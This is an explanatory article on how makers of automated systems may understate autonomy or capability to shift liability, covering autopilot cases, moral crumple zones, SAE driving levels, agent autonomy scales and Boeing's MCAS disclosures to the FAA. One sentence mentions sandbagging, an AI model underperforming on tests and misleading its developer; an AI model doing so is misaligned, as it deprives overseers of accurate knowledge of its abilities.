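# Understating AI Autonomy and Capability to Avoid Legal Responsibility

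## Who answers for an automated system

Understating an automated system means describing it as less autonomous or less capable than it is. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or checking each step. Capability is what the system can do when someone uses or tests it well, regardless of what its owner normally allows. Legislators and regulators often attach duties to these properties. For example, a rule may apply only to vehicles that drive without supervision, or only to AI models above a stated level of ability. A legal trigger is the feature that such a duty depends on.

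In principle, a developer can gain in two ways by claiming that its system does less than it really does. The claim may keep the system below the threshold for required testing or reporting. It may also leave a human formally in charge, who is then the obvious person to blame after an accident. But developers also have a strong commercial reason to overclaim, because customers pay for autonomy, and companies tend to advertise more of it than their systems have. Whether a company understates or overstates what its system does depends partly on who pays when the system fails.

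### Negligence, product liability and regulatory duties

Someone who sues for negligence must show that another party owed them reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused the harm. Courts judge that care by what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, so they have to start from a person, or a firm acting through people, and ask what they knew and could control. Software cannot be careless in this sense. The legal scholars Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer (2019) note in *Minds, Machines, and the Law* that a number of areas of law require a particular mental state for liability, so a machine's liability there depends on whether a machine can have that state. As long as courts assume that it cannot, they have to look for a person or company to hold liable.

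Product liability falls on the firm that made or sold the product. The claimant has to prove a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, but under strict liability does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Control still matters, because a manufacturer is responsible for its product in the uses it intended or could foresee, and it can defend itself by arguing that the user ignored the instructions.

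Regulatory duties differ from both in that they apply before anything has gone wrong. They require a named party to test a system, register it, report incidents or install safeguards. That party may be the developer, who builds the system, or the deployer, who uses it on customers, staff or the public. The developer often also decides which category its system falls into, as carmakers do when they place their own features on the SAE scale of driving automation.

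Understating a system's autonomy or capability can help a developer in negligence, product liability and regulation. If the manual describes an aid that needs constant watching, a user who stopped watching looks negligent, and the developer can cite the manual as a warning in a product liability case. The regulatory benefit is probably the most secure, since the developer gets it without any accident or trial. But courts do not have to accept a manufacturer's description of its product, and a judge or jury may look at what the system actually did. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* also offers some evidence that the label alone matters in court. In its experiment, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one in identical circumstances.

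### Autopilots and the pilot in command

Aviation has the longest record of such disputes. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, reviewed the history of the autopilot, expecting to find that liability had moved towards designers as machines took over the flying. In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic controlled by a punched-card program while most of the crew played cards and read. Lawsuits over autopilots began in the 1950s, but responsibility mostly stayed with cockpit crews and their airlines.

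Courts in several of the cases ruled against pilots for not using the automation. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed while trying to land in the wake of a large jet. The court found that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence, and held that the pilot had caused the crash by leaving it off. When the autopilot was suspected of failing, the defendant was usually the airline. After an autopilot malfunctioned and a sudden manoeuvre injured a passenger, a California appeal court required American Airlines to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable.

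Manufacturers did better in court. *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) concerned an airliner that had flown into a mountain for no apparent reason. The plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without noticing, because the switch had no guard. Bendix, the manufacturer, had warned about accidental operation in its equipment manual, and the court treated that warning as a kind of guard.

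Plaintiffs could win when the evidence survived. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's manufacturer because there was proof that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned when it needed to disengage. But a crash usually destroys that kind of proof, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers.

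A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, underlies the cases. It makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. US certification guidance for smaller aircraft also relies on the pilot to correct autopilot malfunctions. It allows for a delay of three seconds in cruise, and one second on approach, between the pilot recognising a malfunction and starting to correct it. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported those figures. They called the operator a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for actions that many people and machines shared.

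### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) turned this history into a general concept. A car's crumple zone deforms in a collision, absorbing the force to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, she argues, the human operator can similarly end up taking the moral and legal blame for a failure over which they had little control. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human. Elish was writing after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when the safety driver faced possible criminal charges, but her two main cases are older.

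On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The automation shut down the reactor and the turbine and started the backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Meanwhile, the backup water could not get through because a test crew had left valves closed two days earlier.

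The operators in the control room saw many alarms but very little of what was happening. No instrument showed them directly how much cooling water there was. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout, concluded that the system had too much water, and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The 1979 President's Commission was more careful. It attributed the accident to "human, institutional, and mechanical failures" and to deficient training, but also concluded that the operators had turned what should have been a minor incident into a major accident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but she objects to the framing, which left out the designers of the control room and the managers who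 had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Thirty years later Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. On the A330, a computer translates the pilot's stick inputs into movements of the control surfaces. In normal mode it overrides any input that would stall the plane by tilting the wings so steeply into the airflow that they lose lift. In the fallback mode, which Airbus calls alternate law, the computer does not provide this protection.

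The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law, a control mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and it hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the readings failed.

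What the pilots could perceive is more disputed here than at Three Mile Island. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither copilot mentioned it. Elish concedes that they had enough information to react, but points out that neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the control stick. She also points out that the warning stopped at the most extreme angles, because the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The copilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbuses and had flown little by hand.

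American news coverage in 2012 focused on the pilots. The BEA had stressed that it does not apportion blame, but its summary of causes mostly lists things the crew did or failed to do.

The courts took far longer and reached a different conclusion. Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but the Court of Appeal revived it. In 2023 a trial court acquitted both companies. It found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The companies had blamed pilot error, but France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that the judges held them "solely and entirely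 responsible". Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, and Airbus noted in its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' earlier submissions.

The verdict partly supports Elish's idea. She expects crumple zones to form immediately after a well-publicised accident, and one did here. The blame took 17 years to shift, which was a long wait for the pilots' families and an advantage to a manufacturer. But because it did shift, blame in the press does not settle liability in court. Elish says her article covers how people perceive blame, mainly in America, and not legal theories of liability.

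### From blame to understatement

Elish writes that the human component may take the blame "accidentally or intentionally", and most of her evidence concerns the accidental kind. Nobody planned for the Three Mile Island operators to take the blame. The control room was badly designed, reporters worked from official press releases, and "human error" in practice means the error of whoever was nearest. Certification also contributes, because an autopilot that hands over within the prescribed time counts as working correctly, even if no human could realistically cope with the handover. Any failure is then attributed to the pilot.

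Her counterexample, the Therac-25, shows what can stop the pattern. This radiation therapy machine of the 1980s gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who complained of pain, and investigators had traced the fault to the software before newspapers reported the story.

Responsibility can stay with the human operator even when nobody understates what the system can do. When Airbus introduced its first fly-by-wire airliner, an expert told a newspaper in 1986 that it would protect the people aboard "from any dumb moves by the pilot". This bold claim carried little legal risk, because the pilot-in-command rule applies however capable the autopilot is. There is more to gain from understating a system where the legal duty depends on what the system is.

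A charge that a developer understated its system to escape responsibility therefore needs more than an operator who took the blame unfairly. It needs three findings:

- The description was lower than what the system did. The comparison is with behaviour in use or in good tests, and the manufacturer's stated intentions do not settle it.
- The developer knew this when it gave the description, or kept to the description after finding out.
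- The description reduced a duty or a liability, so that under an accurate one the developer would have had to do more, or pay more.

Air France 447 meets only part of this test. The Paris Court of Appeal's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists among the faults that Airbus underrated the failure of the speed probes, keeping it at "Major" when "Dangerous" would have allowed the European regulator to order corrective action. The rating understated a hazard rather than autonomy, and in the court's view it removed a regulatory burden. But the case is weak on knowledge. The court described Airbus's silences and delays as negligent, and its summary of the offence refers to clumsiness, inattention or negligence, none of which requires that anyone thought the rating false. The regulator had also reviewed the icing incidents itself, confirmed the severity rating and decided against making new probes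 mandatory.

A developer can be cautious without understating its system's autonomy. If it has little test data, it may reasonably assume the worst about its product and tell people to supervise it. That instruction concerns reliability, and the developer can give it while admitting that the system acts alone for long stretches. Suspicion is more justified when the developer has logs showing that nobody supervises the system but still cites the instruction as proof that the system is only an assistant.

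A company can overstate a product's autonomy or capability to buyers while understating it to regulators or courts. It can also blame a failure on its system's "autonomous behavior". An essay on AIhub points out that this seems to explain the failure but hides the people who set the permissions and authorised the deployment. Since both overstatement and understatement can help a company avoid responsibility, the test has to ask what a particular description achieved. Sandbagging is a separate problem, in which an AI model itself underperforms on a test and its developer may be the one misled.

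## Automation scales and who assigns the level

Legislators who attach a duty to autonomy need a way to specify how autonomous a system is. They have mostly borrowed scales that engineers and professional bodies wrote for other purposes. Some of these scales let developers choose the level of their own products, a practice called self-classification.

The oldest scale in common use comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous undersea robots did not exist, and the paper recommended adding modest computer help while leaving planning and decisions to people. Its scale describes ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later restated the scale in *A model for types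 and levels of human interaction with automation*.

At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

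The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most for assigning blame. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, but at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so someone who looked away has in effect approved the action. Most later scales include a version of this step. No official body assigns the ten levels, and they have no legal force of their own.

### The SAE levels for driving

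SAE International, an association of aerospace and automotive engineers, publishes J3016, the standard that contains the automation scale carmakers use. It first appeared in 2014. SAE took most of the scale from levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had drawn up for a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE added a top level and a longer set of definitions.

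The automation levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) depend mainly on three definitions. The "dynamic driving task" is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or the route. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, which may include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. "Fallback" is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain. A person or the system must then take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop.

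The levels follow from these definitions:

- At Level 0 the driver performs the whole driving task, even if the car can brake in an emergency.
- At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed.
- At Level 2 it does both, and the driver watches the road and supervises.
- At Level 3 it performs the whole driving task within its domain, and a person must take over when asked.
- At Level 4 it also performs the fallback, still within its domain.
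- At Level 5 it does all this wherever a typically skilled person could drive.

SAE calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories and do not rank technical sophistication. A shuttle that runs on an enclosed course at an airport can be Level 4, and engineers have built such shuttles for decades. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has to solve a much harder problem. A law that applies from Level 3 upwards treats the categories as a ranking.

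### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

Level 2 and Level 3 features can look the same to a passenger, since both may steer and control speed for an hour without help. They differ in how the system and the person behind the wheel divide the work.

In driving automation, a Level 2 feature recognises and responds to only some objects and events, so the driver must handle the rest, supervise the feature throughout and take over immediately when necessary. A Level 3 system does all the monitoring while engaged, including of its own performance, and the person may look away.

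Levels 2 and 3 also differ in whether the driver can rely on a warning. A Level 2 driver cannot, because noticing problems is part of the driver's job. A Level 3 system must detect that it has failed or is about to leave its domain, then issue a "request to intervene" early enough for the person to respond. It continues driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person need only be receptive, which SAE distinguishes from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having watched for it.

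A Level 3 system must also prevent anyone from engaging it outside the conditions it was designed for. At Level 2 the driver judges whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on, and so takes on responsibility for the choice of road as well.

Both levels rely on a human for the fallback, and a person who neglects that role still holds it. In SAE's terms, someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 system drives is still the "fallback-ready user", and someone who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver.

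The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out on 20 September 2026 and describes the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 more plainly. Its short description of Level 2 is driver support "with continual driver supervision necessary", and that of Level 3 is automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". SAE says these descriptions are not the definitions.

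The word "limited" is the weak point in the definition of Level 2. According to the 2021 edition, a Level 2 feature has limited detection and response, meaning it cannot recognise or respond to some events. SAE sets no numerical threshold. Every driving system misses some events, as people do, so a manufacturer could truthfully call even a very good one limited. In a close case, the level then depends on whether the manufacturer expects a person to cover the gaps.

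### Design intent

Automation levels apply to individual features of a car. One vehicle can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, all running on much the same hardware and software. The car's level at any moment is the level of the feature the driver has engaged.

Under J3016, the manufacturer of a feature determines its domain and level and defines its proper use. In the 2021 edition, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International's practical reason is that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. For example, a car's going fifty miles without help on a test drive does not show whether the manufacturer expected somebody to be watching. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, an industry consortium's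 study that SAE cites, also concluded that correct classification needs a description of proper use from the manufacturer.

Bad performance therefore does not automatically lower a level. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle is still Level 5. SAE does not discuss features that perform better than their label, but the same logic suggests that good performance would not automatically raise the level either. In the 2026 edition, SAE International still defines each party's role by the system's design, not necessarily by what anyone actually does.

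This gives a manufacturer a lot of room, though the 2021 edition sets two limits. First, SAE says the assignment typically rests on what the manufacturer knows from designing, developing and testing the feature. A company whose engineers are building a feature to run unsupervised would find it awkward to defend a Level 2 label as its design intent. Second, SAE considers it incorrect to call a prototype feature Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it on the road, if the maker designed it to be Level 4.

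SAE cannot enforce either limit. Use of the standard is voluntary, it imposes no requirements, and SAE calls the levels "technical rather than legal". A regulator who disputes a label, such as Tesla's classification of its driver assistance as Level 2, has to look for evidence of intent in the company's documents and conduct.

The SAE levels have acquired legal weight, and the standard lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among its purposes. Some US states have defined "autonomous" vehicles roughly as those at Level 3 and above. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. In effect, the level a manufacturer assigns to its own vehicle can determine whether a law applies.

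### One program, two labels

Carmakers increasingly buy their driving software from suppliers, so the same program can end up in very different products. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Stellantis and the software company Wayve had put one "AI Driver" into prototypes of a small electric Fiat and a Maserati SUV, and had demonstrated both as supervised driving. But suppose two other companies buy a single program from one supplier. Maker A sells it in a family car as a Level 2 feature, while Maker B installs it in a taxi as a Level 4 feature that works in one city.

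In A's car the driver must watch the road throughout the journey, even while the car handles every junction. If the car hits a cyclist, the police and the insurers will probably look first at the driver, whose job was to intervene. The cyclist can still sue A for a defect, and A will point to the manual's instructions. The usual vehicle safety rules apply, but a state law that covers only Level 3 and above does not.

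Nobody in B's taxi has to watch the road or respond to an alert. Anyone on board is a passenger, even in the driver's seat. After the same collision there is no driver to blame, so the claim is against B or the company that runs the taxis. State rules for automated vehicles apply, and some states require B to get authorisation before it carries anyone without a driver.

Both labels may be correct. A's car may lack the back-up brakes or steering needed to stop safely after a failure. Or A may allow customers to use the software on any road, while B confines it to streets it has tested thoroughly. The same program could reasonably be Level 2 across a country and Level 4 in one district. SAE also acknowledges that a manufacturer may set the operating domain for business reasons such as revenue and risk management.

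The case is harder when these differences disappear. If A's car has the same equipment as B's taxi and drives the same streets in the same weather, the only difference left is A's instruction to the driver. A's label then understates what the system does in that district and shifts the first claim from A to its customer. Whether A knew the label was too low depends on what its own logs contain and whether it has seen B's test results.

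### Medical software and AI agents

The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies medical software differently. It publishes the Current Procedural Terminology, or CPT, the set of codes that US doctors use to report and bill for their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI software into three categories for the wording of those codes:

- Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score or offering an interpretation. A doctor has to interpret the result.
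- Augmentative software derives something new from the input, such as a risk score. Adding or averaging the data is not enough.
- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches its own clinically meaningful conclusions without a doctor's involvement at the time.

The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor accepts or rejects it. At Level II the doctor has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, much like level 6 on the undersea scale. At Level III the software starts an intervention on its own and continues it unless a doctor steps in.

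The AMA bases the category on the software's output and its role in care, which leaves less room for understatement than a category based on design intent. If a program already produces an independent diagnosis, telling doctors to double-check the diagnosis should not make the program assistive. The company or medical society that applies for a billing code first argues for a category, but the AMA's CPT Editorial Panel decides the wording.

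The categories mainly affect payment. In *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI*, Robeznieks writes that the taxonomy "creates a path to payment" for AI services. A higher category does not relieve the doctor of responsibility. In the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, Dr Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the taxonomy, expected autonomous devices to remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". Under the AMA's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, Level III software acted unless a doctor took the initiative to contest it. The panel's May 2026 revision also requires doctors to oversee the software and review its performance.

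Scales for AI agents are much newer. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates its levels with one agent and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user is an operator who plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator who edits the agent's plan, divides the work and can take over any part of it. At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for feedback, and the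 user may have no way to take direct control. At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. At Level 5 the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The paper's main argument is that an agent's autonomy can change while its model and tools stay the same. The developer chooses the level of autonomy, which can be low for a very capable agent or high for a weak one, such as a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. This distinction helps in spotting understatement, because a truthful claim of low autonomy reveals little about capability. Nor can a developer prove that its agent is closely supervised by showing that it is bad at difficult tasks.

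For now, developers choose the level themselves. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue certificates stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it behaves at a given level "and no higher", and the third party would run its own tests. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as Level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. If it doesn't, the testers add user involvement step by step until it succeeds.

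This would replace a stated intention with a measurement, which SAE considers impossible for cars. It may be easier for agents, because a tester can log each time a program asks for help. The method would still have trouble with approvals that users give without thinking, which worry Feng and colleagues. They point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs none. A developer could move an agent from Level 5 to Level 4 by adding a confirmation button and changing very little else.

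The level numbers are also easy to misread. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with one that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. The AI is the consultant at level 2 of the Morris scale, whereas the user is the consultant at level 3 of the newer one. Even so, companies have begun to base rules on the levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to classify agents that organisations build for themselves, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

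| Scale | What it measures | Who assigns the level | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, levels 1 to 10 | How a person and a computer share a decision | Nobody officially; researchers apply it themselves | None of its own |
| SAE International, Levels 0 to 5 | Who drives, who watches and who handles the fallback, by design | The manufacturer, for each feature | None of its own, but some state laws begin at about Level 3 |
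| AMA, assistive, augmentative and autonomous | What the software's output contains and how doctors use it | The applicant proposes, and the CPT Editorial Panel decides | Shapes billing codes; doctors keep their duty of judgment |
| Feng and colleagues, levels 1 to 5 | How much user involvement the developer designed in | The developer; the proposal is for a third party to certify it | None so far; some organisations may use it for internal controls |

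### The case against levels

The bluntest criticism came from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. In briefing slides on the findings of its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board advised the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. The board was nonetheless in favour of autonomy, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* reported at the time that the board wanted the military to use autonomy more, and more aggressively.

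The board saw autonomy as a set of capabilities, and thought that designers often overlooked how operators and machines work together. A single number for a whole aircraft shows neither its separate capabilities nor how it shares work with its operator. A drone might hold its course for hours without help while a person selects everything it photographs, so neither "high" nor "low" describes its autonomy. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) describes the proposed replacement as a three-facet framework that includes the scope of control at each level of command.

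The driving levels have drawn similar complaints. SAE admits that, for simplicity, it combined a system's role and the conditions in which it operates, which are separate things, into one scale. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* discusses the standard's difficulty accommodating hybrid kinds of automation. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. Car buyers see the levels in the media and consider them when choosing a vehicle. The study found that the taxonomy is less clear to people than it is supposed to be, and that the topics it covers don't match what they need to know.

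Defenders of the levels reply that without agreed terms, engineers, legislators and journalists would each mean something different by "self-driving", a word that SAE discourages for this reason. Kim and colleagues accept much of this argument. They found that specialised terms make communication more efficient, and they concluded that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward", although they want SAE to keep revising its own.

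The two sides partly have different uses in mind. The Defense Science Board was advising people who design and buy military systems, and who can describe each function separately if one number is too crude. A legislature that wants to require permits for some cars has to set a threshold, and manufacturers will care which side of it their cars fall on. Replacing the levels with a longer, more accurate description would not remove that interest if manufacturers still wrote the description. For the problem of understatement, who assigns the level and whether anyone else can check it matter more than the number of levels.

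## Boeing's flight-control software on the 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need for a new airliner, relying on what the manufacturer tells it about the aircraft. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA had out-of-date information from Boeing about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that later played a central role in two fatal crashes. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but its history is useful here because investigators obtained internal Boeing documents that show why staff wanted to play the software down.

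Most of the evidence comes from two documents. One is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that is openly hostile to Boeing. The other is a statement of facts from the Justice Department, attached to its 2021 settlement with the company. Boeing agreed that the statement was true and promised not to contradict it in public.

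### What MCAS did

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so the engines had to go further forward and higher on the wings. As a result, the nose tended to pitch up during a high-speed wind-up turn, a tightening spiral that test pilots fly for certification and that airline passengers should never experience. The FAA could have refused to certify an aircraft that behaved this way.

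Boeing wrote MCAS to correct the problem. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots did not have to command or approve this.

In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and only when the aircraft was pulling a certain G-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The speed range grew from roughly Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which includes take-off and landing. The limit rose to 2.5 degrees per activation, more than four times the original, because the stabiliser has less effect at low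 speed and must move further. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, moving the stabiliser much more than 2.5 degrees in total.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Birds and airport equipment regularly damage these sensors. An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing built for an Air Force tanker, took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the MAX version was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

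Boeing did so partly because it expected the pilots to step in if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed the crew would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a failure all 737 pilots learn to handle, and respond within about four seconds. FAA guidance contained the same assumption. Reviewers from the FAA and foreign regulators found no studies supporting that guidance, much as Elish and Hwang had found none supporting the figures for smaller aircraft.

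Boeing had evidence that four seconds was an optimistic estimate of pilots' reaction time. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". Two pilots are a tiny sample, but the slow response should have worried engineers who were relying on every airline crew to respond quickly. The House committee found that Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 and never passed it to the FAA or to airlines.

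The assumption about pilots also meant that Boeing's safety rating for MCAS did not require a second sensor. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not be able to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing rated a mistaken activation below catastrophic because it expected trained pilots to catch it. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told committee staff that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second result.

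### "An addition to Speed Trim"

When a manufacturer updates an existing model, an FAA office called the Aircraft Evaluation Group compares the new version with the old one and sets the "differences training" that pilots need to switch. Training levels run from A, which can be as little as reading a bulletin, to E. A pilot can complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet. Level D takes pilots off paying flights to train in a full-flight simulator, a machine that costs millions of dollars.

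Boeing aimed for the MAX to require no more than Level B pilot training and told its customers to expect this. The MAX would then be cheaper than a rival Airbus to adopt for airlines that already flew the 737. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In a December 2014 email, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, imagined being blamed for losing Level B and costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

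In May 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to refer to MCAS. The company's compliance database recorded the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. One suggestion was to drop the name. According to the minutes, which an employee emailed on 7 June, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function. The group decided to keep using the name internally and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 function that also adjusts the stabiliser automatically.

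The group checked this plan with a Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf, and the employee agreed. Such delegation was routine, and by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The description was technically correct, since MCAS is part of the speed trim system, but it made the software look more familiar than it was. The regulators' joint review concluded that Boeing should have presented MCAS as a new feature. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, the document in which the FAA works through an unusual design question. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

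In June 2015 Forkner and others told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in high-speed wind-up turns, which was true at the time. On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at low speed, which made that description false. A few hours later Forkner emailed the FAA to ask permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

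According to the Justice Department, Forkner knew by 15 November 2016 at the latest that MCAS could activate at low speed, because it did so that day while he was flying a simulator. This was three months after the FAA had provisionally chosen Level B training. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. Two days later the training group sent them its draft report on the MAX to check. Boeing's edits deleted a reference to MCAS, again because it supposedly worked outside the normal envelope, and Forkner asked again for the deletion in January 2017.

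The report the FAA published that July specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The manuals that US airlines gave their pilots also omitted it. Forkner talked one airline out of requiring its own simulator sessions, and boasted to a colleague that his efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

### Two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, bad angle-of-attack data led MCAS to push the nose down when nothing was wrong with the aircraft's pitch. It did this more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Investigators who recreated the failure in a simulator found that after two activations without a pilot response,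 the control column was too heavy to move.

The pilots took much of the early blame. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, but neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the software to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. After the second crash a month later, Boeing and the FAA continued to cite the pilots' actions.

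This was an unusual moral crumple zone because most MAX pilots did not know the system existed. Unions at American Airlines and Southwest said their members learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. The copilots of Air France 447 had at least been taught about alternate law. The blame also shifted much faster than in the Air France case. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and Boeing accepted responsibility in a criminal settlement less than two years later.

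### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA's training group. It deferred the prosecution for three years in exchange for $2.5 billion. JD Supra (2021) lists the components as $1.77 billion for airline customers, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

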